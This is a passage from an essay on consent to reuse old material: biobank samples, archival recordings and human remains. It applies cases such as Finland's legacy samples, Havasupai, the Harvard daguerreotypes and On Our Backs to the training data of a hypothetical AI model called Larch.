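UCLA Health's *This human anatomy atlas has a horrific history* describes how the physician Kalyanam Shivkumar, disturbed by the origins of Pernkopf's atlas, began a decade-long effort to produce free anatomy atlases by ethical means. If these prove as useful in surgery, surgeons will no longer be able to justify using Pernkopf's by the need to save a life.

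## Consent over time: the experience of biobanks

Unlike Pernkopf's victims, most people whose tissue sits in hospital stores agreed to something, usually an operation or a blood test, and often decades before anyone thought of the research that now uses the tissue. A biobank is an organised collection of such samples and the donors' records, which researchers can apply to use. People who run biobanks have long had to decide how much an old consent form permits, as Larch's clinic must in 2030.

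### What each kind of consent permits

Suppose a surgeon removed a woman's tumour in 1995 and the hospital kept a slice of it. In 2030 a company wants to train a diagnostic model on scans of thousands of such slices, a use nobody had in mind in 1995. Whether the hospital may supply hers depends on the kind of consent it has.

| Kind of consent | What the donor has agreed to | What the hospital may do in 2030 |
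|---|---|---|
| Specific | One named project | Nothing, until it asks her again |
| Broad | A wide class of future uses, such as "medical research" | Supply the slice if the new use falls within that class, normally with an ethics committee's approval |
| Dynamic | The uses she has chosen so far, through a website or other continuing contact where she can change her answers | Ask her about the new use and follow her answer |
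| Presumed | Nothing expressly, but the hospital treats her failure to object as agreement | Supply the slice unless she has objected |
| Withdrawn | Nothing any more, because she has taken back an earlier permission | Nothing new, though finished studies normally stand |

Kelten Talu, Toper and colleagues (2020), in *Pathology and Biobanking*, list two intermediate forms of consent. Partially limited consent covers the current project and some possible later research, while multilayered consent lets donors choose from a detailed list of options.

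Broad consent covers a class of uses, and people disagree about which uses belong to it. The form that Larch's clinic used may or may not cover a commercial language model. Finland's Biobank Act defines biobank research to include product development, so a company can use samples without involving a university. A donor who agreed to "research" could easily have pictured something narrower. The Act also gives donors a right to limit their consent, but *Legacy samples in Finnish biobanks* (Salokannel, Tarkkala and Snell, 2019) found that the forms offered only a yes or a no.

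Dynamic consent avoids the argument by asking donors about each new use, but this works only if they answer. Some will have died, moved or stopped reading the messages, and the hospital needs a rule for them. If it treats no answer as a yes, those donors are in effect under presumed consent. If it treats no answer as a no, they are in the same position as donors who gave specific consent.

Presumed consent is the weakest basis, because a failure to object shows agreement only if the donor knew about the plan and had an easy way to refuse.

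Withdrawal of consent is almost never retroactive. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, but this does not make earlier use unlawful. The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, gives people a right to opt out of the reuse of their health records for research and similar purposes, but researchers who already hold a permit to use the records may continue to do so.

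### Approval after the fact

Suppose the clinic writes to its patients in 2030, and one woman replies that she doesn't mind how the company used her letter in 2024. Her reply can permit the company to use the letter from then on, because this is ordinary consent to future use. It may also end her complaint about the past. Philosophers disagree about whether it could retroactively make the 2024 use permissible.

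Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that consent cannot be given retroactively. Consent allows someone to do what would otherwise be wrong, so it has to come before the act. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff, an owner later approves of a theft, but this doesn't turn the theft into borrowing. Rights would also protect people poorly if everyone had to wait to see whether the victim later approved.

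The main defence of later consent is Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009). Chwang holds that consent, whether earlier or later, rests on "not minding", meaning that a person gives up the right to press charges or demand compensation. This is different from being glad. If a prankster throws someone's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, the owner can be glad of the outcome and still want payment for the soaked belongings. Conversely, a graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish to see it cited, but he didn't mind and told the student so. A patient could likewise be pleased that Larch exists and still want compensation for the use of her letter.

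Critics object that later consent makes the morality of an act depend on luck, because lightning might kill the person before she can give it. Chwang replies that prior consent also depends on luck, since a meddler might trick a surgeon into believing a patient had agreed. If people judge the surgeon by what she could reasonably expect, she did nothing wrong, and neither did someone who reasonably expected an approval that never came.

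Chwang acknowledges that this reply leaves later approval with no role of its own. If reasonable expectations are what matter, the expectation justifies the act and the approval adds nothing. A developer who relies on this argument must show that in 2024 it had good grounds to think people wouldn't mind. For Larch's books it had none, given the Authors Guild's poll. Even with good grounds, a developer who could easily have asked first but chose to guess took a risk with other people's rights, and it deserves some blame for that even if everyone later approves.

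Witmer-Rich (2011), in *It's Good to be Autonomous*, traces the disagreement about later consent to different ideas of what consent is for. John Stuart Mill valued consent because people are the best judges of their own interests. On that view later consent makes good sense, because people are usually better judges of an experience afterwards, as they are of a film after seeing it. Joel Feinberg valued consent because each person is sovereign over her own life, and Joseph Raz because choosing for oneself is part of living well. On either view later consent comes too late, because nobody can choose whether something happens after it has happened.

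Witmer-Rich reports that British and American criminal law does not recognize consent given after the act, except in rare property cases. In a 1908 Georgia case, a man had ridden someone else's animal without permission. The owner let him choose between a whipping and paying for the animal, and he paid. Prosecutors charged him anyway, but an appeal court reversed his conviction because the owner had accepted the use afterward. The court limited this exception to wrongs that concern only private property.

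The case of Larch's books is fairly close to the case of that animal. If an author mainly objects to not having been paid, most of her complaint goes away when the company pays her. A patient who objects that strangers decided what to do with her medical history has lost a choice, and her agreement in 2030 cannot give it back. In both cases the later approval settles the complaint and permits future use, but the company still acted without permission in 2024. Chwang could accept much of this, because giving up the complaint is most of what he means by consent.

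### Ratification in agency law

One legal doctrine, ratification, does apply retroactively. If an agent (someone who acts for another person, the principal) signs a contract without authority, the principal can adopt it later, and the law then treats the agent as having had authority from the start. *Ratification*, by DeMott, the legal scholar who led the drafting of the standard American restatement of agency law, explains the doctrine's conditions.

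The principal must know all the material facts, and her approval must identify the act she is approving. DeMott illustrates this with *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case about a man injured in a car accident. His lawyer settled his claim for $25,000 without authority, cashed the cheque and disappeared with the money. A fund for the clients of dishonest lawyers paid the man $25,000. The other driver's insurer then argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court refused to treat the ratification as clearly established, because nothing he had signed told him that taking the money would ratify the settlement. Similarly, an author who accepts compensation for the copying of her book has not approved the copying by doing so.

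Silence is usually poor evidence of approval. South African courts read it as ratification only when no other interpretation is reasonable. In German law, the other party to the contract can demand an answer, and if the principal doesn't reply within two weeks, that counts as a refusal. But silence can be stronger evidence when the principal knows the facts and keeps the benefits, or has let similar deals stand before.

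The doctrine of ratification doesn't fit most data collection, because the collector was never anyone's agent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) summarises a case in which the plaintiff sued three lenders and two marketing companies, arguing that they had ratified an unlawful text-message advertisement. The court found that four of them could not have ratified it, because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be. The fifth had an agency relationship with the sender, but it didn't know of the violation and had no information that should have made it investigate.

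The forum's users cannot ratify the copying of their posts, because the company behind Larch was acting for itself and not as their agent. The clinic could ratify its deal with the company if a junior manager had handed over the letters without authority. That would bind the clinic to the contract, but it would not mean that the patients had consented.

Even where ratification applies, it only determines who is bound by a transaction, and the agent still exceeded her instructions. American law generally releases the agent from the principal's claims, unless the principal ratified only to avoid a loss. French and Belgian law let the principal adopt the contract and expressly keep any claims against the agent. This is a useful model for Larch because a patient could license future use of her letter and still reserve her complaint about 2024.

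The conditions are also a sensible standard for any company that asks for consent after the fact. It would have to tell people what it did and what its AI model now does, and ask for consent to that particular use. A US model jury instruction, the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, similarly requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events.

### Donors who have died, disappeared or heard too late

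A donor who has died can no longer waive a complaint or permit a new use. Any claims her relatives have are separate from hers. As Gunderson notes, deciding on another person's behalf works only when the decider knows what that person would have wanted. An institution can argue that the donor would have agreed, citing anything she said and the answers of similar living donors. It should present this as an estimate of her wishes, not as consent.

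When donors cannot be found, it is hard to know how to interpret their silence. Chwang points out that having no attitude towards something is different from not minding it, and a person who has never heard of a biobank has no attitude towards it. Treating all these donors as refusing is safer for their rights, but it can remove most of a collection even when few donors object. Someone other than the institution that wants the samples should decide whether to treat silence as refusal.

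People who are asked only after the model is earning money can at least consent or refuse. They know more than they could have known in 2024, which on Mill's view makes their judgment better. They also have less power, because refusing cannot undo the training and the company may offer little or no payment. Witmer-Rich notes that legally valid consent requires enough freedom as well as knowledge and competence. An author who accepts a fee under these conditions has probably licensed future use, but she has hardly agreed that the original copying was acceptable. The company also chooses when to ask, and can wait until the model is popular. For the request to be fair, refusing must have some effect, such as keeping her book out of the next training run.

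### Finland's ten million samples

Finland has dealt with legacy samples on a larger scale than most countries. Its Biobank Act, which took effect in September 2013, made informed consent the main rule for new samples but let hospitals and research institutes move their old collections into the new biobanks without consent. Salokannel and colleagues, relying partly on the biobanks' own rough estimates, report that six hospital biobanks took in about 9.95 million diagnostic samples from 2.9 million people, along with about 980,000 research samples. By the end of 2018, all ten Finnish biobanks together held 108,000 samples with biobank consent, equal to about 1% of the legacy total.

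Each transfer needed approval from a regional ethics committee and the health supervisory authority. Patients had a right to object, but the law let biobanks announce a transfer on their websites and in some daily newspapers instead of writing to patients. In September 2017, the biobank in Tampere announced that it was taking over 1.8 million samples from as far back as 1963. The same year, a biobank in Oulu received 2 million blood serum samples from a national maternity collection. Nurses and doctors had drawn these to screen pregnant women for HIV, syphilis and hepatitis. The collection covers 98% of women who were pregnant in Finland between 1983 and 2016. Some of them have since left the country and are unlikely to read a Finnish newspaper.

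The government's reasons were that the samples already existed and were valuable for medical research, and that it hoped to attract investment. But an official steering group acknowledged that the notices did not respect people's right to control their own information. Salokannel and colleagues also object on constitutional grounds. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee holds that an exception to the consent rule must not become the main way of processing personal data, as it plainly had in Finnish biobanks. Officials had expected the transfers to finish by January 2018, but the transfers continued through that year, and a 2018 draft law proposed extending the procedure to collections begun after 2013.

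The Finnish procedure presumes consent with very little basis. The main problem is the newspaper notice, because a letter to each living patient with a simple way to refuse would have given those patients a real chance to object.

### An Irish biobank without its consent forms

Asking everyone for consent again is difficult. Kuriakose, Annuk and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting participant Consent in archival records*, checked the files of all 8,925 people who had joined a cancer biobank at the University of Galway since 1998. They found the biobank's own consent form for 5,852 people, a form from some other study for 1,218, and no proof of consent for 1,855, or 21%. Before 2019, when staff began making forms in triplicate and scanning them, the share without verifiable consent averaged 24%.

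A missing form doesn't show that a donor never agreed, because staff had sometimes sent the only copy to the patient's hospital chart. The database listed 1,561 people who joined between 2014 and August 2019 as having consented, but 318 of them had no form on file. A search of medical charts found only 15 of these forms. The database entries were not fully reliable either. When auditors picked five participants at random, one had valid consent and two were records created by mistake.

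The biobank considered asking donors for consent again. Its early forms had not routinely asked for permission to recontact them, so staff thought of approaching patients at follow-up appointments. They picked seven former breast cancer patients at random and found that only one still attended the hospital. Kuriakose and colleagues also cite an Irish study that tried to get consent from nearly 2,000 breast cancer patients after the fact. On 104 occasions, family doctors advised against contacting patients, for health or emotional reasons. Of the patients contacted, 76% replied, but 22% of the replies were unusable because of errors or gaps. The study obtained 399 usable samples, about a fifth of the original group.

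In 2019 the Galway biobank instead applied to a national committee that can waive explicit consent if the public interest in the research significantly outweighs the need for consent. In January 2025 the committee granted a declaration, effective from January 2024, for people who had joined between April 1998 and October 2008. The declaration allows the biobank to keep their personal data while staff continue to seek fresh consent at clinic visits. At least 206 people without proof of consent had died by 2020, and the GDPR does not apply to dead people's data.

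Kuriakose and colleagues work with the biobank, so they have an interest in keeping its samples. Their figures are still a good reason not to require new consent from everyone, because most of the losses in the earlier study cannot be attributed to known refusals. The waiver also has an advantage over Finland's notices, because a committee openly sets consent aside for a stated reason, without anyone pretending that the donors agreed.

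### Exemption, settlement and destruction

The UK's Human Tissue Act 2004 took a simpler approach. Parliament passed it after inquiries revealed that hospitals, notably Alder Hey in Liverpool, had kept the organs of dead children without their parents' knowledge. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Act generally requires consent to store or use human tissue for research, with an exception for some anonymised tissue from living patients. It also grandfathers "existing holdings", meaning it exempts material that institutions already held for such purposes when the consent rules took effect on 1 September 2006. Pathology archives therefore didn't have to trace decades of patients, or even issue a public notice as the Finnish law required. The exemption removes only the legal duty to get consent, and under official guidance institutions should still respect any wishes they know of.

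The Havasupai case shows how broad wording in a consent form can fail. The Havasupai are a small Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, and many of them have diabetes. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from more than 200 members. The form gave the purpose as studying the causes of behavioural and medical disorders, but members believed the research was about diabetes. Researchers later used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins.

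Members learned of these studies in 2003 and sued. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and to return the remaining blood. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the form covered the studies. A lawyer could argue that it covered the schizophrenia research because schizophrenia is a behavioural disorder, but it is hard to see how it covered the research on migration. What researchers had told the donors in person mattered more to them than the form's wording.

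Texas lost its whole collection of stored newborn blood samples because it had kept them without asking parents. Hospitals prick newborns' heels and test spots of blood for inherited diseases, and from 2002 the state health department kept the leftover spots. Five parents sued in 2009, arguing that this was an unconstitutional search and seizure. That year the legislature allowed storage unless parents objected, but the new law did not make up for the lack of permission for spots already stored. The department settled and agreed to destroy about 5.3 million spots. It later emerged that the state had supplied several hundred to a military laboratory that was building a DNA database. Texas has since required parents' agreement to keep spots for research.

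Destroying the spots gave the objecting parents what they wanted, but it also eliminated spots from families who might have agreed to their use, and researchers lost a resource for studying childhood disease. The state could have quarantined the spots while it wrote to parents, which would have left both destruction and research use possible, but parents would have had to trust a department that had already kept the spots without telling them.

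### What carries over to training data

A biobank manager can destroy a stored sample. The equivalent for Larch is deleting a letter from the dataset, which doesn't change the trained weights. Biobanks have a similar problem, because a donor who withdraws cannot remove her contribution from published research. The Galway samples, for example, were used in an international study of breast cancer genes that included samples from over 420,000 women. If one of these women withdrew now, the study's estimates of risk would not change.

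Developers might therefore adopt the biobanks' usual rule that withdrawal affects only future use. This is reasonable for an estimate averaged over 420,000 people, which reveals practically nothing about any one of them. But a language model may be able to recite parts of a letter, and the company goes on selling the model's answers. It is also unclear what "future use" means for a model. If it means future training runs, Larch can keep running indefinitely after a patient withdraws, but if it includes every answer the model gives, the model itself has to be changed. A consent form for AI training should specify which of these it means.

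*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes two related problems with consent to the use of data in generative AI. People can't foresee what a model will produce from their data, so their consent is poorly informed from the start. An actor might agree to the use of her voice for audiobooks, and the model could then produce hate speech or political endorsements in that voice. Consent is also hard to withdraw, because developers adapt models repeatedly and may train later models on the output of earlier ones. Pistilli and Trevelin say that some influence of the data may remain even after retraining, but for a model retrained from random weights this is true only if the new dataset still contains copies of the material or text derived from it. They are right that the cost of retraining is a serious obstacle. The French data protection authority recommended in 2024 that developers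 who still have their training data retrain periodically to honour people's requests, unless this would be disproportionate.

Contacting the people whose data trained a model is usually harder than contacting a hospital's patients. The Galway biobank knew its donors' names, while Larch's forum has pseudonyms and perhaps dead email addresses. A developer that fine-tunes someone else's model may never have seen the original dataset, so it doesn't know whom to ask. Removing names can make this worse. Kelten Talu and colleagues distinguish coded samples, where someone keeps a key that links each sample to its donor, from anonymised ones, where that link may be permanently lost. Many legal systems let researchers use old anonymised samples without consent. But a patient whose clinic has destroyed the key can no longer withdraw her letter, because nobody can tell which one is hers. If the clinic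 had kept the key and restricted access to it, it could ask for her consent in 2030.

The Irish committee's test would be easier to apply to AI than the consent forms. An independent body could ask whether the public interest in a model significantly outweighs the need for consent from people nobody can reach. A model that catches dangerous drug combinations might pass, but one that mainly writes advertisements probably would not. AI developers generally don't need approval from such a body before they train on scraped text.

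### Separate consent for training, outputs and distribution

Recent proposals try to narrow what people agree to by splitting consent into stages. The GDPR already requires separate consent for separate purposes when consent is the legal basis. Some newer website signals apply a similar idea. Cloudflare's Content Signals (2025) let a site state separate preferences for training and for the use of its content in AI outputs. A 2025 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, also covers search.

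*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, by researchers at Sony AI, goes furthest, distinguishing three permissions. A musician could allow a developer to train on her recordings, allow users to request songs in her voice when the finished model runs (at inference), and allow them to distribute the results. She could agree to one without the others and attach conditions, such as permitting a song for private use but forbidding its release on a streaming service.

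In the proposed system, one software agent reads a user's request and picks out any named person or work. A second agent looks these up in a consent registry, and the model generates the song only if the request meets every condition there. By default, anything not in the registry may not be used. Rights holders can change their entries, revoke them, or set them to expire. The system logs each use so that it can pay the rights holders.

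In the researchers' example, the musician Grimes lets people use her voice with their own original material but not with someone else's song. When a user requests "Rolling in the Deep" in her voice, the system refuses because of this condition and because the song isn't in the registry, then suggests a request that the conditions would allow. Some actors already have a limited version of this choice. Pistilli and Trevelin describe agreements between the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two voice companies that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how the companies use their voices, though it remains unclear how much protection this offers.

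The Sony AI researchers acknowledge several problems. A song can have many rights holders who disagree, and nobody can consent on behalf of a whole genre. People will try to trick the checks, and someone has to run the registry. Famous artists would probably earn far more from it than unknown ones. Many artists oppose generative AI in their field even if they can consent to some uses and refuse others.

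For Larch, the main limitation is that the registry checks only what a user names. Someone who asks how to fix a dripping tap doesn't mention the forum member whose post helped the model learn the answer, and nobody asks for advice in the style of a particular patient's letter. For the forum member and the patient, the decision about training is still the one that matters. Even for a musician, revoking an entry only suppresses certain outputs and leaves the influence of her recordings in the weights. Revocation also works only while the developer controls the model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without the registry.

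## Archives, museums and the claims of descendants and communities

A biobank can write to at least some of its donors, but by 2030 many of the people who recorded their memories in Larch's fishing community in the 1970s will have died. The objection comes from the community's elected council, which never signed a release. Museums and archives have dealt with similar claims for decades, some made by descendants of a person in the collection and others made on behalf of a whole people.

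An item in an archive may also be evidence of a wrong. In 1850 a scientist who wanted to prove that Black people were inferior had an enslaved man photographed half-naked. The picture degrades the man, but it also proves what the scientist did, and destroying it would destroy some of the proof.

### Steps between keeping and destroying

An archive has many options besides destroying material. The table shows how the usual ones would apply to the fishing community's recordings, roughly in order of how much control the archive gives up.

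| Measure | What the archive does | Complaint it answers | Complaint it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New description | Names the speakers and corrects a demeaning catalogue entry | The catalogue insults or ignores the speakers | Anyone can still use the recordings |
| Label with community terms | Adds a notice that the council forbids commercial use | Users don't know the community's rules | Users can ignore the notice |
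| Removal from display | Takes the recordings out of an exhibition and keeps them in store | Visitors treat private stories as entertainment | Researchers can still use them without asking |
| Restricted access | Lets people listen in the reading room but not make copies | Strangers copy and spread the stories | The archive alone decides who may listen |
| Takedown | Removes the recordings from its website | Anyone in the world can find them | Other people keep the copies they have made |
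| Shared authority | Decides jointly with the council on each request | The community has no say | The archive still holds the originals, and some families may disagree with the council |
| Return | Hands over the originals and the rights | The archive has no right to them | Copies remain elsewhere, and past harm remains unrepaired |

Institutions often combine these measures. In 1991 the Cline Library at Northern Arizona University agreed with the Hopi Tribe not to reproduce sensitive images of ceremonies or put them online without the tribe's written permission. Visitors can still see the images at the library, according to the First Archivist Circle's *Protocols for Native American Archival Materials* (2007). The American Philosophical Society (2014) has a similar rule for material that Indigenous communities identify as sensitive. Both rules allow study but prevent web crawlers from collecting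 the material.

An archive can also remove part of an item. A New Zealand digital library published an 1896 book on Māori tattooing without its pictures of preserved human heads, because it did not have the descendants' permission. Robertson recounts in *Not All Information Wants to be Free* that the library also offered to withdraw other pictures of ancestors at a family's request and replace them with a note explaining why. The Digital Transgender Archive (2026) redacts private information from its scanned files but leaves the original documents intact.

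New descriptions can erase evidence if archivists are careless. The First Archivist Circle suggests that archivists explain or replace derogatory words in original titles. Replacing a word spares readers the insult, but later researchers can't see how the collector regarded the people he described unless the archive keeps the old title somewhere.

### The Harvard daguerreotypes

In 1850, the scientist Louis Agassiz, a Harvard professor, commissioned daguerreotypes, early photographs on metal plates, of seven enslaved people in South Carolina. They included a man named Renty and his daughter Delia, whom Joseph Zealy photographed stripped to the waist. Restitution Matters' *Harvard Relinquishes Photographs of Enslaved People in Historic Settlement* describes how Tamara Lanier, who identifies Renty as her great-great-great-grandfather, sued Harvard in 2019 for wrongfully possessing the pictures.

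In 2022 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Lanier's claim to own the images but let her seek damages for emotional distress, according to Particle News' *Harvard to transfer early slave daguerreotypes to African American museum*. Harvard settled in May 2025, agreeing to give up the images of all seven people and paying Lanier an undisclosed sum. The plates went to the International African American Museum in Charleston, South Carolina, the state where Zealy took them. The museum opened an exhibition of them in October 2026, hoping to teach visitors about the atrocities of slavery, as Hansen (2026) reports in *Charleston's IAAM opens new exhibit of 1850 Daguerreotypes Collection*.

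*Harvard returns photos of enslaved ancestors after lawsuit*, a statement on the settlement from Lanier's lawyers at Ben Crump Law, says she was asking for the photographs to be transferred to Charleston so that the public could see them. She objected to who held them and whose story they were used to tell, so taking them down would not have resolved her complaint. Because the plates went to a museum, Harvard could give them up without accepting her account of her ancestry, which it had not verified. The settlement left other complaints open. Harvard did not acknowledge her claim to the photographs, and a visitor may still feel that showing Renty and Delia undressed repeats what Agassiz did.

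### Human remains at the Smithsonian and elsewhere

The Smithsonian Institution, which runs the US national museums, holds the remains of more than 30,000 people, including about 250 brains. The curator Aleš Hrdlička, who wanted to prove that white people were superior, built much of the collection. Kendall Adams, writing for the UK's Museums Association in 2024, reports that Hrdlička dug up the graves of about 1,000 Alutiiq people on Kodiak Island in Alaska and shipped their remains to Washington.

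The Smithsonian has been unusually open about applying present standards to old collections. In April 2022 it adopted a policy that lets its museums return items for ethical reasons. The Smithsonian has acknowledged holding collections it would not acquire today, according to ArtDependence's *Smithsonian Adopts Policy on Ethical Returns of Looted Items*. Its head, Lonnie Bunch, said the institution should decide what belongs there "using our contemporary moral norms", Returning Heritage reports.

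A task force that Bunch set up applied this approach to human remains in early 2024. It recommended that the Smithsonian offer to return the remains of people who had not consented to its keeping them. It also wanted descendants or their communities to give documented, informed consent before the Smithsonian collects, keeps or displays any remains (Museums Association, *Smithsonian moves towards informed consent principle for human remains*, 2024). The Smithsonian removed all human remains from display, even prehistoric ones, and aimed to return all its Native American remains by 2030. Ellen Stofan, its under-secretary for science, made the argument against continued use when she told Kendall Adams that hardly anyone had thought about consent in the 1920s, but that it should guide the museum now.

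A museum can take human remains off display in days, but returning them takes much longer. An anatomist at the University of Edinburgh told Kendall Adams that a single return can take up to five years. The American Museum of Natural History in New York holds hair clippings from more than 2,700 Native Americans, gathered for the 1893 World's Fair. Decatur (2026) says in *July 2026 Update from the President* that staff started reviewing the related archival records in 2023 and have now begun contacting 150 tribes. The museum would hardly know whom to contact without those records.

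Many collections have no such records. In 2024, an American association of anatomists and one of anthropologists each published guidance on old collections. Champney (2026), who served on both groups, compares the two in *The Development of Recommendations for Legacy Anatomical Collections*. Both treat institutions as custodians of human remains rather than owners, and require them to consult "communities of care", meaning the relatives or cultural groups best placed to represent the dead. The anatomists' recommendations are voluntary. The anthropologists proposed penalties that include expelling members, but people in the United States can still legally buy and sell most remains that are not Native American.

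Finding the right community can itself do harm. A laboratory might identify a skeleton's origin by cutting a sample from the bone, which some communities consider desecration. Champney would put the wishes of the dead, or of those representing them, above the institution's need to know. Developers face a milder version of this when they must read private letters to find out whose they are.

Strict consent rules are also hard to apply when there is nobody to ask. In 2025 a British parliamentary group proposed making it an offence to display human remains without appropriate consent, except for religious and funerary purposes. Eight archaeology bodies objected. According to the Museums Association, they were worried about ancient remains from British soil, for which nobody can give consent, and about everyday objects such as a Victorian brooch containing a lock of hair.

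### Authority that belongs to a group

Individuals normally sign consent forms for themselves, but some knowledge belongs to a group, and no single member may be entitled to give it away. In 2006, nineteen Native American and non-Native archivists, librarians, curators and scholars met in Arizona to write the Protocols. They held that privacy can belong to groups as well as individuals, and that a tribe may have good reason to keep ceremonies or medical knowledge from outsiders.

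The First Archivist Circle also asks archives to recognise that the conditions for ethically acquiring, keeping and using knowledge "change through time", and to give priority to a community's rights where someone collected material against its laws or against present professional ethics. It says archives should contact the tribes connected with their holdings, consult them about sensitive items, and return originals that collectors obtained by theft or deception. Archives should ask permission to keep copies of what they return, and may need copies to prove former ownership.

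The Society of American Archivists endorsed the Protocols in August 2018, eleven years after their publication, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *About the Protocols for Native American Archival Materials*. They remain a professional standard without legal force. In most cases, according to Northern Arizona University, a community can't compel an archive to restrict unpublished material unless it proves that privacy was breached, that the material was collected illicitly, or that the archive has no right to hold it.

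The CARE principles extend this thinking to data. Indigenous researchers and their allies drafted them at a workshop in Botswana in 2018. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, define Indigenous data broadly, including information about a people's land and individual members as well as its oral histories. The four principles are:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data, for example through better public services.
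- **Authority to control:** They should set the rules for their data, even when someone else holds it.
- **Responsibility:** People who work with the data should build respectful relationships with the communities it comes from and help them use it themselves.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples should assess the benefits, harms and possible future uses by their own values.

Carroll and colleagues intend CARE to work alongside FAIR, an earlier set of principles under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. Larch's archive acted in the spirit of FAIR when it put the recordings online, which made them easy for the company to take. Under CARE, the archive would first have asked the community whether it wanted strangers to find and reuse the recordings.

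CARE is less useful for conflicts inside a community. It also rests partly on Indigenous peoples' right to govern themselves, which the United Nations affirmed in 2007. The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* treats the ideas as relevant to other research too, and they would suit a non-Indigenous fishing community with an elected council. They fit Larch's repair forum less well. Its users share a website but no institutions or inherited knowledge, so it makes more sense to ask them individually.

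### The withdrawal of *On Our Backs*

*On Our Backs* was an American lesbian erotic magazine that first appeared in 1984. According to Xtra's *The radical legacy of 'On Our Backs' magazine*, the company Reveal Digital got permission in 2011 to digitise most of the back issues, which it later put online. Robertson, a librarian and former sex worker, learned of this in March 2016. She had friends who had modelled for the magazine before the web existed, and she asked Reveal Digital to take the issues down until it had the models' consent.

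One woman told Robertson that she had posed in 1993 for a photographer's book, under a contract for limited use. In 2002 she found the pictures in *On Our Backs*, with her real name on the cover. She now worked in the technology industry and feared what a search for her name would bring up. The writer Amber Dawn had chosen to appear in the magazine because she could deal with its editors and knew its audience, and digitisation removed both conditions. Among an editor's papers at Cornell University, Robertson also found contracts that gave the magazine only one-time or time-limited rights.

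Reveal Digital relied on a court ruling that lets publishers reissue a magazine digitally without asking each contributor, if they keep its original printed context. At first, a model who wanted her picture removed had to find the rights holder herself. When asked which community it had consulted, the company named the libraries that funded the project. It withdrew the magazine on 24 August 2016, citing minors' access to pornography, contributors' privacy and the need for wider consultation.

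Peggy Glahn, the company's programme director, argued the opposing case in Emery, Robertson and Glahn (2016), *Heard on the Net*. She said that asking every contributor would cost too much and would leave "gaping holes" in the historical record. She called redaction a form of censorship but accepted that privacy sometimes justifies it. Heather Findlay, the magazine's last publisher, remembered the models as brave women who had posed as a political act, and she wanted as many people as possible to see them.

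Glahn's point about cost is fair for a small company, but the British Library's experience with the feminist magazine *Spare Rib* suggests that the gaps need not ruin a collection. The library hired someone to trace as many as possible of the 4,558 contributors, and a new law let it publish work whose owners it could not find after a diligent search. Robertson reports that the library redacted about 20% of the content and put the rest online. The withdrawal of *On Our Backs* ended scholars' easy access but did not destroy the historical record, because Reveal Digital took most of its source material from research libraries, which could keep digital copies in closed storage.

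### Whether removal protects people or erases them

People who want material removed argue that each new exposure repeats the original injury. Amber Dawn experienced digitisation as a violation of her body and her right to choose. In a House of Lords debate on African remains in British museums, Paul Boateng said "the hurt continues from generation to generation". Robertson rejects weighing the interests of researchers and the people who modelled as if both had equal stakes, because the researchers may gain a promotion while the people who modelled may lose their jobs.

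Opponents of removal reply that it can harm the people it is supposed to protect. The Pitt Rivers Museum in Oxford once considered putting online only what communities had explicitly approved. Its director, Laura Van Broekhoven, told Kendall Adams that many communities want the material online, because otherwise they can't know the museum has it. Champney observes that some institutions quietly cremate and bury unwanted collections to be rid of responsibility for them. The archaeologist Martin Smith adds that future generations might have learned from what a museum destroys.

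The two sides disagree less once the purpose of the record is clear. A family can learn from a catalogue entry that a museum holds their ancestor's photograph, without the photograph being shown to everyone else, but someone who needs to check the material itself must have access to it. Robert Berger could show that the Dachau hypothermia records contained signs of fabrication only because the records had survived. This favours keeping the material but restricting access to it, at least until the people with the closest claim have decided what they want.

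A community may want an item in an archive destroyed. The First Archivist Circle says that some items, such as a photograph of a sacred ceremony, should not last forever. An archive that consults a community and then overrules every request for destruction has not shared any authority. The archive should be prepared to destroy an item, depending on how it acquired the item and whom else the item concerns, and to keep only as much of a record as the community accepts.

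### Who may speak

Some people leave clear instructions about their remains. Charles Byrne, an 18th-century Irishman famous for his height, asked to be buried at sea so that anatomists could not get his body. The surgeon John Hunter bought it anyway, and the Hunterian Museum in London displayed the skeleton for more than 200 years. Kendall Adams reports that Byrne's descendants consider the skeleton vital for understanding his rare condition. Their view matters, but relatives should not be able to override a wish he expressed so plainly. Descendants and communities have a stronger claim to decide when nobody knows what the dead person wanted.

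Communities may also be divided or want something that outsiders don't expect. Some groups that learn what Edinburgh holds are content for it to stay there. Some Naga people in India want their ancestors back but, having become Christian, are unsure which rituals to use. Surveys don't settle these matters either. When National Museums Northern Ireland asked visitors about its display of an Egyptian woman's mummified body, 83% supported displaying such remains sensitively, while 30% found it offensive and unnecessary. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% agreed with both statements. The respondents were also museum visitors, most of whom have no claim on her.

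The First Archivist Circle asks each tribe to announce who speaks for it and asks archives to contact the tribe's leadership. If a community doesn't respond to a good-faith request, the archive may proceed as it sees fit. This rule keeps archives from waiting forever, but it is hard on communities with few staff. The New York museum wrote to about 100 groups, in three rounds, about objects from two closing galleries. By July 2026 it was in discussion with about 40 of them, but the others may still object.

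In the fishing community, the council might reasonably decide how shared knowledge is used, such as the location of fishing grounds, and a speaker's family might decide about stories of her marriage. Many recordings will contain both. If the council and the family disagree, the archive could let either one block a use for the time being. This gives a lot of power to whoever objects, but the two can later agree to lift a restriction, whereas nobody can withdraw a story once it has spread.

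### Restriction and a record of what was removed

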